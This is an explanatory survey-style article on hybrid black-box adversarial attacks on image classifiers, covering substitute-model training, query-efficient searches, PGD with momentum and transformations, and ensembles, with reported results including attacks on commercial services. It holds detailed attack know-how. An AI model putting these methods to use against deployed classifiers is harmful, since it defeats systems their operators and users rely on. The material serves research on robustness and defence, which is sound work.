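# Hybrid adversarial attacks: combining a substitute model with a limited number of queries to the target

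## What a hybrid attack is and why an attacker would combine two methods

A hybrid adversarial attack combines two methods of making a machine-learning model give wrong answers, each of which can also be used alone. The attacker prepares misleading inputs on a substitute model, which they hold and can inspect, and then tests or improves those inputs by sending a limited number of queries to the target model, the one they want to fool. A query is one input to the target together with the answer it returns. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "beagle", often with a confidence score for each possible label.

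The attacker uses these methods because they cannot see the target's internal workings. A company that sells image recognition over the internet typically gives customers an interface, or API, for sending pictures and receiving labels. It does not share the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model labels a picture. Researchers call this the black-box setting. Most early work on adversarial examples studied the white-box setting, in which the attacker also has the parameters and can find a misleading input largely by calculation.

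### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the classifier, x for an ordinary picture that f labels correctly (the seed), and c(x) for its true label. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that f labels wrongly, where δ, the perturbation, is a list of changes to the pixel values that obeys a size limit:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers. The subscript p specifies the measure of size. With p = ∞, the usual choice in black-box research, the size of δ is the largest change to any one value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, every value in the picture may change, but none by more than 0.05. With p = 2, the size is the Euclidean length of δ, so one spot may change a lot if the rest of the picture hardly changes.

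The limit on the size of δ roughly represents the requirement that a person looking at the picture should notice nothing odd. Without it, an attacker could change the classifier's output just by replacing the beagle with a photograph of a fire engine. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that fools the classifier.

The attacker's goal determines which misclassifications count as success. If the seed is a photograph of a beagle, an untargeted attack needs only f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), so any other label works, such as "basset hound" or "teapot". A targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a label the attacker picked beforehand. If that label is "fire engine", then "basset hound" is a failure. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack needs one specific label.

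### Two pure methods

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the substitute to craft the altered picture. Because they have the substitute's parameters, they can compute the gradient of its error with respect to the picture, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the error would grow if that value rose slightly. They shift every value a little in the direction that raises the error, cut back any change that exceeds ε, and repeat. (For a targeted attack, they instead lower the error measured against "fire engine".) Once the substitute gives the wrong answer, the picture is a candidate, and the attacker sends it to the target, hoping it works there too. In the strict form that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, the attacker makes no queries to the target while crafting candidates.

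The hope has some basis, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible pictures where the predicted label changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that how often candidates transfer depends on this similarity. It also depends on whether the attack has found a weakness that many models share or only a quirk of the substitute. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), Suya, Chi and colleagues attacked several substitutes together, and about 64% of their targeted candidates succeeded against a target trained on CIFAR10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. On ImageNet, the rate was 3.4% with several substitutes and 0.2% with the best single one. These results are old, and the study left out several techniques for improving transfer that other groups had already published, but they show that a pure transfer attack can fail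 almost completely on realistic pictures.

A query search dispenses with the substitute and works from the target's own answers. With confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient they are unable to compute. Let s(x) be the score for the label of interest, eᵢ a change to pixel value i alone, and h a small step. Then

gᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

which takes two queries per pixel value. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so one full estimate costs 1,568 queries, and the attacker needs a fresh estimate for each step. The first attack built this way, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), averaged over two million queries per picture on ImageNet. Later versions probe random directions across the whole picture instead of one pixel value at a time, which can bring the price of a step down to two queries, at some loss of accuracy. Other searches estimate no gradient: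 they try a change, keep it if the score moves the right way, and try another.

When the target returns only a label, the attacker has no scores to compare, and small changes to the beagle picture usually leave the label at "beagle". The attacker therefore starts with a picture that already gets the desired label, such as a real fire engine, and repeatedly halves the distance between the two pictures to find the point where the label flips. They then move the picture closer to the beagle, keeping it on the "fire engine" side of the boundary, until its difference from the beagle fits within the limit.

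Targeted attacks can take far more queries than untargeted ones. According to Suya and colleagues' survey, several methods that receive full scores from the target find many untargeted examples in fewer than 100 queries. The two searches in the 2019 study averaged roughly 19,000 and 44,000 queries for each targeted example on ImageNet. Every query takes time, may incur a charge, and gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack.

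### What each method lacks

A transfer attacker can easily compute exact gradients for the substitute model, but not for the target. If a candidate fails on the target, the attacker doesn't learn how close it came or which way to change it. An attacker running a query search learns about the target from each answer, but starts with no idea where its weaknesses lie and uses a large part of the query budget to find them.

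Combining the two methods lets each improve the other. A candidate made on the substitute may fail on the target but still lie closer than the unmodified seed to the region the attacker wants to reach, because the two models' boundaries are similar, though not identical. A query search that starts from the candidate then has less distance to cover. The queries can also improve the substitute. Each one gives the attacker an image and the target's answer to it, and many of these images lie near the target's boundary, where the two models are most likely to disagree. The attacker can train the substitute on these pairs to bring it closer to the target. Even a single query is useful because it shows whether a given candidate works.

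A hybrid attack is not guaranteed to succeed. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that black-box methods in general, including transfer attacks, offer no assurance of success on the target. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists two drawbacks of relying on substitutes: their training data must closely resemble the target's, and building them takes heavy computation when the target is complex. A hybrid attacker faces both drawbacks and must also query the target. Combining the methods is worthwhile only if the substitute saves enough queries to justify the offline work of obtaining it, and a substitute whose decision boundaries are quite different from the target's may save none.

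### What the attacker has to work with

Whether the bargain is even open depends on the attacker's resources. Suya and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey along four dimensions.

Attackers differ in query access, meaning the ability to query the target before sending the final adversarial input. Some have none, such as a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detection software but cannot test files on it first. Such an attacker can only run a transfer attack. Others can query the target, but the service's rate limits, their budget and their fear of discovery restrict how much. A few can query without limit, for instance when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a sealed hardware enclave that hides its parameters.

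Second, targets differ in the feedback they return. A target may return only the predicted label, confidence scores for the k most likely labels, or scores for every label. Scores for every label suit the gradient estimates described above. Commercial services more often return only the top k scores, since there is little reason to send customers a score for every label when a system has tens of thousands of them. Yet the survey found only one earlier attack designed explicitly for such partial scores.

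The third and fourth dimensions concern the data the attacker starts with: how much its images or labels overlap with the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. In many published experiments, the attacker collects no data and instead downloads a pretrained classifier that someone else has released. The survey by Suya and colleagues counts these attackers as having no data of their own, but rates data quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. If that model and the target were both trained on ImageNet, the attacker is classed as having complete overlap despite collecting no images.

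Hybrids that use pretrained substitutes all fall in a single cell of the resulting table, where the attacker sees full scores for every label and the substitutes were trained on the same distribution of data as the target. This is about the easiest setting for a black-box attacker. According to the survey, the setting closest to real commercial interfaces is one with no overlap between the substitute's training data and the target's, because the owners of these interfaces rarely disclose their training data. A large saving in queries measured in the easiest setting is good evidence that the mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to a commercial service.

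### Two types of hybrid

The same survey divides hybrid attacks by which method helps the other. In the first type, the substitute helps the query search. It can supply a better starting point, as with the failed candidate above, or narrow the changes to try, so that the attacker samples from directions that worked on the substitute instead of all possible directions.

In the second type, the attacker uses queries to improve the substitute, and may retrain it on the target's answers. An attacker with several substitutes may instead use the answers to decide how much weight to give each one when attacking them all together. One exception to this scheme, according to the survey, is an attack that combines queries with techniques for explaining a model's decisions to pick the most transferable model from a set. Some attacks belong to both types.

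Newer attacks combine the two methods more closely. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, in which the attacker uses substitutes to model what successful perturbations tend to look like, keeps part of that model, and fits the rest with queries to the target. Its extension, MCGAttack, trains a generator of perturbations across many substitute tasks so that it can be adapted to a new target with a few queries. In DifAttack, the attacker trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial pictures to separate the features that make a picture adversarial from those that determine its appearance, and then searches over the adversarial features alone. According to the paper, the drawback of all three is that they depend on substitutes that transfer well or on extra training before the attack begins.

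### How the idea took shape

Katy Warr's practitioners' handbook *Strengthening Deep Neural Networks* (2019) names four patterns of attack on real systems: direct, replica, transfer and universal transfer. It ends its discussion of them with a section on "Hybrid Approaches and Trade-offs". Judging by their names, the patterns differ mainly in where the attacker develops the attack: on the target itself, on a copy of it, or on another model that stands in for it. Universal transfer appears to be a more general form of transfer. In chapter 7, *Attack Patterns for Real-World Systems*, Warr writes that the choice among them depends on the attacker's access to the target and knowledge of it, and may also depend on how covert the attack has to be. Laboratory comparisons, which mostly count successes and queries, rarely include covertness.

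Suya and colleagues published the first systematic study of the combination the same year, and the transfer rates above come from it. Their literature review describes two groups that had already mixed a substitute's gradients into a query search and others that had trained substitutes on a target's answers, so their claim that earlier research treated transfer attacks and query searches independently is a little too strong. They were the first to test several ways of combining the methods side by side. Of the three they considered, they found only one generally useful, which was starting the query search from a failed candidate.

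In their algorithm, each method helps the other, which makes it a good worked example. The query search begins at the failed candidate, but the attacker still measures the size limit from the original seed. Otherwise, the changes from the two stages could add up to something a person would see. The table follows the beagle picture through a targeted attack of this kind. The algorithm assumes the attacker already has the substitutes, and the first row covers how the attacker might get them.

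| Stage | What the attacker does | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a substitute | Downloads pretrained classifiers for the same task, or trains one | None for a download; often many if the target's answers serve as training labels |
| Craft a candidate | Alters the beagle picture, within the limit, until the substitutes answer "fire engine" | None |
| Test | Sends the candidate to the target | One |
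| Stop | Keeps the picture if the target also answers "fire engine", and turns to the next seed | None |
| Search | Otherwise starts a query search from the failed candidate | Up to the query budget |
| Retrain | Tunes the substitutes on the answers from the search, whether or not it succeeded, before the next seed | None beyond those already spent |

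## Obtaining a substitute model and training it on the target's answers

An attacker can obtain a substitute in three ways. The easiest is to download a public classifier for the same task, which takes no data, no queries and hardly any computing. But the attacker has to use the model as it is, even if it matches the target poorly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, used one downloaded ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152, to attack five others by transfer alone. Their untargeted attacks fooled the targets on only 44% to 69% of the images.

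Alternatively, the attacker can train a model on data that resembles the target's. This takes no queries either, but somebody must collect and label the pictures. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, point out that the models they consider learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples, which rules this out for many attackers. Computing can also be expensive. For *Defense That Attacks*, the researchers trained 36 ImageNet models on Google's cloud processors, and each vision transformer (a newer design of image classifier) took 300 passes through the training data.

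The remaining way is to send pictures to the target and train the substitute on the labels it returns. The attacker needs few pictures and no labels of their own, so this works even when nobody has published a suitable model or dataset. However, it uses queries, which the target's operator may notice. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by downloading a model and tuning it on the labelled pictures that a query search produces as by-products.

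### Training a substitute on labels from the target

Papernot and colleagues developed the best-known version of the third route, which assumes that the target returns only a label. Suppose the target classifies handwritten digits. The attacker collects a small initial set, say ten pictures of each digit, which need not come from the target's training data. Knowing only that the inputs are images, the attacker can choose a convolutional network for the substitute, the standard design for images at the time. They then send the 100 pictures to the target, record the labels, and train the substitute on the labeled pictures.

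A hundred pictures are too few, so the attacker has to make more. Adding random noise to the existing pictures did not work: the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for. The researchers used the substitute's own gradients instead. If the target gave picture x the label y, and F_y(x) is the substitute's output for that label, the new picture is

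x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

The attacker raises or lowers every pixel value by λ, set at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing whichever direction increases the substitute's output for y. The output varies most along these directions, so the attacker needs more of the target's labels there to get the substitute's boundaries right. The attacker sends the new pictures to the target for labeling, adds them to the old ones, retrains the substitute and repeats the process.

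Since every picture yields one new picture, the collection doubles each round. An attacker who starts with n pictures has made n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Starting with 100 pictures, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the researchers let the collection double only for the first σ rounds. In each later round, they made one new picture from each of κ randomly chosen pictures, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. They also reversed the step direction every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of their valid range.

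The researchers tried the method on three commercial services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, that trained and hosted classifiers for customers. They uploaded MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to each service, let it build a model whose workings they could not see, and attacked that model. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the substitute's training began with 150 MNIST pictures, and 78.72% when it began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The attack that began with the trackpad digits used 6,400 queries.

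For Amazon and Google, they compared a neural network substitute with a logistic regression substitute, a much simpler model that gives each pixel a fixed weight for each label. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
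|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The logistic regression did well against Amazon after only 800 queries, probably because Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which the researchers inferred from the documentation. The rates are also high because each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, about ten times the limit of 8/255 common in later work on small colour images, and because both services misclassified about 8% of the digits even without an attack.

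### Why the method scaled poorly

Papernot and colleagues' test on German traffic signs shows some of the difficulty. The signs fall into 43 classes, and each picture has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for a digit. The researchers started with 500 or 1,000 pictures instead of 100, which by their formula comes to 32,000 or 64,000 queries after six rounds. The target, trained on their own machine, misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered signs at the same limit of 0.3. They say that larger inputs and more complex models raise the number of queries, and suggest that defenders could use both to hinder the attack.

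ImageNet would require far more queries. Ten starting photographs for each of its 1,000 categories would lead to 640,000 queries after six rounds. Even that many might not be enough, since the added pictures are all small variations on the first ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that the substitute must have the capacity to approximate the target. For photographs that means a large network, which generally needs a lot of labelled data.

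Later attempts to choose or generate better pictures had the same problem. In *SemiAdv*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an active-learning attack, which picks the pictures whose labels should be most informative. The better of its two variants succeeded on 88% of digits after 1,600 queries, but on only 73% of CIFAR10 pictures after 6,400. A method that generates all its training pictures from scratch succeeded on only 29% of CIFAR10 pictures after more than ten million queries.

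### Getting more out of each answer

Fan and colleagues' own attack, SemiAdv, adds pictures that the target never labels. The attacker gathers a large unlabelled collection, sends a random part of it to the target, one query per picture, and receives only labels. The substitute guesses the labels of the rest. For each unlabelled picture, the attacker makes several cropped or resized copies, averages the substitute's scores over them, and sharpens the average:

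pₖ = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

Here p̄ₖ is the average score for label k, and T is 0.5. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 for two labels become about 0.69 and 0.31, which makes the guess more definite. After blending pairs of pictures and their labels to create further training examples, the attacker trains the substitute F to minimise

L = mean over labelled pictures of CE(p, F(x)) + mean over unlabelled pictures of ‖p − F(x)‖²

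In the first term, p comes from the target's label, and in the second, from the guess. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right label a low score.

On CIFAR10, untargeted attacks succeeded 47% of the time after 100 queries, 74% after 400 and 84% after 1,600. On digits, success rose from 79% to 91% over the same range. Targeted attacks were harder, succeeding 55% of the time on CIFAR10 and 62% on digits after 1,600 queries. These counts are the total queries used to train the substitute, which can then produce candidates for any number of pictures, whereas a query search needs new queries for each one. But the attacker in these experiments had many pictures from the same source as the target's training data, because the researchers trained the target on half of the standard training set and gave the attacker the other half without labels.

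Ma, Chen and Yong, in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, object that an attacker who trains a substitute this way must start again for every new target. Their Simulator Attack moves most of the training to before the attack, and uses other networks in place of the target. They ran an existing query search called Bandits against 14 networks (16 for TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger pictures) and stored the queries and answers. Each training task consists of 100 pairs of queries to one network. The imitator, which they call the Simulator, trains briefly on the first 50 pairs and then has to predict the network's answers to the other 50. The researchers adjust its starting parameters to make this second error small across many networks, so that it can pick up the behaviour of an unfamiliar one from a few answers. This is a form of meta-learning. At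 both stages the error is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [(p̂ᵢ₁ − pᵢ₁)² + (p̂ᵢ₂ − pᵢ₂)²]

where p̂ᵢ₁ and p̂ᵢ₂ are the Simulator's raw scores for the two queries in pair i, and pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the network's. Training took 72 hours on one graphics processor. In the attack itself, the first ten pairs go to the target, and the attacker tunes the Simulator on the answers. From then on only every fifth pair goes to the target. The Simulator answers the others.

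In untargeted attacks on CIFAR10 with a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, the Simulator Attack averaged 34 to 92 queries per image, depending on the target, against 66 to 151 for Bandits. Both attacks always succeeded. In targeted attacks on TinyImageNet, the Simulator Attack needed 1,959 to 2,558 queries, against 2,724 to 3,550. The paper's abstract claims a reduction of "several orders of magnitude", but its results section reports reductions of at most half.

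One of its experiments also raises doubts about how much the advance training helps. Against the hardest CIFAR10 target, Bandits averaged 151 queries and the Simulator Attack 92. When the researchers replaced the Simulator with an untrained network that learned only from the target's answers during the attack, the average was 105. Most of the reduction therefore came from fitting some model to the answers and using it in place of the target between queries. The three days of advance training helped more with difficult images, reducing the most queries needed for any image from 1,470 to 834. Another attack in the same comparison, which used a single fixed substitute, averaged 64 queries on this target.

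Yang and colleagues' attack, LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), starts from a downloaded substitute and keeps tuning it while the attack runs. It alternates transfer steps with query steps. In a query step, the attacker makes a small change to the picture and sees how far the target's confidence score moves. A good substitute would have predicted that movement from its gradient, so the attacker trains it to do so by minimising a backward loss:

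l_B = mean of [g(x)·(x′ − x) − γ(log P(x′) − log P(x))]²

P is the target's score for the picture's true label, g is the gradient of the logarithm of the substitute's score S for the same label, and γ corrects for differences in scale between the two models. A forward loss, l_F = mean of [S(x) − P(x)]², brings the scores themselves closer together. After every 24 answers, the attacker updates the substitute to reduce l_B + 0.01·l_F.

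The researchers tested LeBA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet-152 as the substitute. Against the target Inception-V3, it averaged 243.8 queries, about 18% fewer than the 295.7 for the same attack with a fixed substitute. The average was 257.8 with the backward loss alone and 276.8 with the forward loss alone, so learning how the target's score changes saved more queries than learning the score itself. These averages leave out failed attempts. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the averages are 302.3 for LeBA and 373.3 for the fixed substitute, a similar relative saving.

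The benefit of the updates depends on the target. They saved less than 5% of queries against ResNet-50, which is closely related to the substitute. Against VGG-16, LeBA averaged 145.5 queries and Square Attack, a pure query search, averaged 142.3, but Square Attack needed 351.9 on Inception-V3. What the substitute learns also helps with new images. Starting with the parameters learned on the first 1,000 photographs reduced the average for another 1,000 from 183.0 queries to 151.3.

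Query searches have improved since these comparisons. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, report an average of 107 queries and a median of 50 against a CIFAR10 classifier, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and no substitute prepared beforehand. With the same limit, the Simulator Attack averaged 248 to 779 queries, though against different networks. For each picture, Krone and colleagues' attack does train a very small network on the target's answers to predict which perturbations will work, much like the untrained imitator that did so well in the Simulator experiments.

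### What makes a substitute useful

A substitute can be mediocre at its task and still be useful to an attacker, because the attacker uses it to find the right direction in which to change a picture. The simplest transfer attack takes a single step of size ε and uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient. If the target's gradient has the same signs, the resulting perturbation is exactly the one the attacker would have computed from the target. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs for 10,000 digits and found that the substitute and target agreed far more often than expected by chance, especially in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. Agreement increased as the substitute was trained further, and substitutes with lower transfer rates shared fewer signs with the target.

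A substitute's accuracy was a weaker guide to how well its adversarial examples would transfer. The substitute that began with trackpad digits classified 67% of the MNIST test pictures correctly, and the one that began with MNIST pictures 81%, yet the rates at which their adversarial examples fooled MetaMind differed by less than six percentage points. Among the traffic-sign substitutes, adversarial examples from one with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two with 71%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

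Their comparison of nine substitute designs on digits doesn't quite fit that conclusion, since the more accurate substitutes mostly transferred better. But the three least accurate had no convolutional layers, unlike the target, and the most accurate copied the target's design. The other five had accuracies between 75% and 79% and transfer rates between 61% and 66%, with no visible link between the two. Resemblance to the target probably explains most of the pattern, and here it also raised accuracy.

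A substitute that agrees with the target on nearly all ordinary pictures can still produce attacks that fail, because the two models' decision boundaries may lie in different places around those pictures. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on digits, a substitute trained with 100 queries agreed with the target on 95% of test pictures, but the attack succeeded only 79% of the time. With 1,600 queries, agreement rose by just over three points and success by twelve. Agreement was a much better guide to attack success on CIFAR10, where it started at only 52% and the two figures rose together to about 85%.

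### Adversarially trained substitutes

*Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, reports that adversarially trained models make good substitutes. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers train a model on adversarially altered pictures with the correct labels. The researchers used standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures and selected a subset for the transfer tests. The substitutes were both versions of four small models (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16), and the targets were both versions of eight larger ones. The researchers crafted untargeted attacks on each substitute from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

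The study reports the targets' accuracy on both attacked and unaltered pictures, so a minimum for transfer can be calculated. If a target's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the attack must have turned at least three quarters of its correct answers into wrong ones.

| Training of substitute | Training of target | Target accuracy, unaltered pictures | Target accuracy, altered pictures | Correct answers lost, at least |
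|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

The choice of substitute matters most when the target is adversarially trained, which is a reason to use robust substitutes against robust targets. Against standard targets, robust substitutes have only a small advantage, and a standard model from the target's family can work better. The standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the standard DenseNet201, a larger model of the same family, to 8.5%, while the adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. The same happened within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. However, an attacker who doesn't know the target's design cannot count on finding a model from the same family.

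The researchers suggest that adversarial training leads models to rely on features that many of them share. They mapped which pixels influenced the classification of an ostrich and found that the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied mainly on the bird's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied mainly on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect many models, while one that disrupts a particular texture may affect only the model it was made for. This explanation is plausible and fits the table, but the evidence for it is a few example pictures.

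The models called "robust" here were trained only against changes of up to 2 on the pixel scale, while the attacks used changes eight times as large. Papernot and colleagues' early tests on digits suggest that this gap matters. Attacks of size 0.3 from an ordinary substitute succeeded 39% of the time when the target had been trained against changes of 0.15, but only about 1% of the time when it had been trained against changes of 0.3. *Defense That Attacks* did not test targets trained against changes as large as the attacker's, and it is an open question whether robust substitutes would do as well against them.

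## Crafting candidates on substitute models and testing a few on the target

Once the attacker has a substitute, the simplest hybrid attack needs only one query. The attacker crafts a candidate offline, sends it to the target, and keeps it if it works. If it fails, they give up on that photograph or make another candidate. This is little more than a transfer attack, and how often it works depends almost entirely on the offline stage.

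### Crafting a candidate

The usual way to alter the picture step by step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In a targeted attack, each step changes the perturbation δ as follows:

δₜ₊₁ = Π_ε(δₜ − λ · sign(∇L(x + δₜ, ŷ)))

L is a loss that falls as the substitute gets closer to predicting ŷ, ∇L is its gradient with respect to δ, and λ is the step size. The projection Π_ε brings the perturbation back within the size limit. For an untargeted attack, the attacker uses the true label in the loss and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

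Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, use a margin loss:

L = max(maxⱼ≠ŷ zⱼ − z_ŷ, −κ)

Here zⱼ is the model's raw score for label j, before conversion to a probability. If "beagle" leads with a score of 9 and "fire engine" has 3, the loss is 6. The loss turns negative once "fire engine" takes the lead, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker aims for, which matters because a candidate that only just fools the substitute may not fool a target that differs from it.

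Step size also matters. With a limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, ten steps of 1.6 cannot exceed the limit. Cai and colleagues got better results with steps of 4.8, which pushed more pixel values to the limit.

### Overfitting to one substitute

More steps make a candidate more effective against the substitute, but can make it less effective against the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. The table gives success rates (%) for some of the untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures, with ResNet-50 as the substitute and a limit of 16.

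| How the attacker crafts the candidates | ResNet-50 (the substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Momentum and learned combinations of transformations | 99.5 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 |

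Perturbations built in ten small steps fooled the substitute, ResNet-50, twice as often as those built in one large step, but they fooled every other model less often. The extra steps overfit the perturbations to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the targets don't share.

Momentum reduces it by averaging over steps. The attacker keeps a running total of gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

and uses the signs of g for the next step instead of the signs of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each step a similar influence. If the gradient for a pixel keeps pointing the same way, the total grows. If it flips from step to step, the contributions mostly cancel. Flips of this kind tend to come from small irregularities in one model's loss, which can otherwise trap the picture in a spot that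 is bad only for that model.

Momentum doesn't remove the problem, however. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) re-evaluated 23 attacks and found that momentum attacks stop improving within about ten steps, and that further steps can lower their transfer rate. Earlier studies had missed this because they ran only a few steps. Which version of momentum an attack uses seems to matter little. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combined three versions with the same set of transformations, and the targets' average accuracy on the altered pictures was 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%.

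With input transformations, the attacker instead alters the picture before computing each gradient, by randomly resizing it and padding it with a blank border, shifting it, or changing its brightness. The perturbation then has to work across many versions of the picture, so it can't depend on exactly how the substitute processes one of them. Developers use the same trick, called data augmentation, to stop a model from memorising its training pictures.

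Researchers have published many transformations since 2019, but some of the reported progress came from unequal comparisons. An attacker can average the gradient over several randomly transformed copies of the picture at each step, and more copies improve every method. Zhao and colleagues give an example with Inception-v3 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the target. VT, a 2021 attack that adds random noise to the picture, reached 68.6% with 20 copies, while random resizing, the 2019 method, reached 65.4% with one. With 20 copies, resizing reached 76.5%. When they tested methods with the same number of copies, resizing and shifting beat the newer methods, and Admix, which blends in pictures of other classes, did worst.

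Wang and colleagues rank these methods differently. Across all models and defences, Admix averaged 56.6%, resizing 49.6% and shifting 38.8%. Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the disagreement. First, Wang and colleagues fixed the step size and the number of steps but kept each attack's own values for the other settings, and Admix normally uses several copies. A version of resizing that also uses several copies averaged 68.1%, well ahead of Admix. Second, their shifting attack smooths the gradient as a shortcut instead of moving the picture, and Li and colleagues found that actually moving it works better.

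Attacks have still improved after these corrections. The learned combinations in the last row of the table averaged 76.4%, and an attack that also adds random perturbations while transforming the picture averaged 91.2%. Wang and colleagues caution that many of the recent gains come from computing more gradients per step. This may suit a hybrid attacker, since computing gradients on the substitute uses no queries.

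The improvement extends to targeted attacks. In the 2019 study by Suya, Chi and colleagues, the best single substitute gave a targeted transfer rate of 0.2% on ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks crafted on a single ResNet-50 with learned transformations, run for 300 steps, reached 80.5% against VGG-16 and 41.5% against ViT. The two studies used different targets and settings, but those differences don't plausibly explain such a large gap.

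A candidate must also still work after it has been saved as an image file and preprocessed by the target. Many services resize and crop pictures before classifying them, and the attacker usually doesn't know how. Li and colleagues found that including each target's normal preprocessing raised average accuracy on attacked pictures from 86.2% to 87.8%, so studies that skip it slightly overstate the attacks' success. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because some experiments use fractional pixel values that these files can't store.

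### Attacking several substitutes together

With N substitutes, the attacker can minimise a weighted sum of their losses:

L_ens = Σᵢ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x + δ), ŷ), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

The attacker runs PGD as before, using the gradient of this sum. The attacker could instead average the models' probabilities or raw scores, but Cai and colleagues found that adding the losses worked as well or better. Adding the losses also works for tasks other than classification.

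Crafting attacks on several substitute models together can greatly raise the success rate. Wang and colleagues' untargeted attacks with momentum, when crafted on ResNet-50 alone, fooled four vision transformers on an average of 23% of pictures. Crafting them on ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks, weighted equally, raised the average to 54%.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, explain this by treating models the way learning theory treats training examples. Imagine a large population of models that could have been trained for the task. For an untargeted attack, the attacker wants a picture with a high average loss over the population, L_P, but can only measure the average over their own N substitutes, L_E. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error as the amount by which the picture's L_P falls short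 of the best achievable within the size limit. They prove that

transferability error ≤ 2 · sup |L_P − L_E|

where the supremum, the largest gap between the two averages, is taken over all inputs. A candidate that raises L_E without raising L_P has overfitted to the ensemble, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

Their full bound on the error has one term that falls as 1/√N and grows with the complexity of the substitutes, and another of the form √((C/N) · ln(H/δ′)). C is a constant, δ′ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and H (simplified here) measures how strongly the substitutes depend on one another. If they are independent, the second term also shrinks as N grows. But if each new model resembles the earlier ones, ln H can grow in proportion to N and cancel this benefit, so twenty near copies of ResNet-50 may help little more than one.

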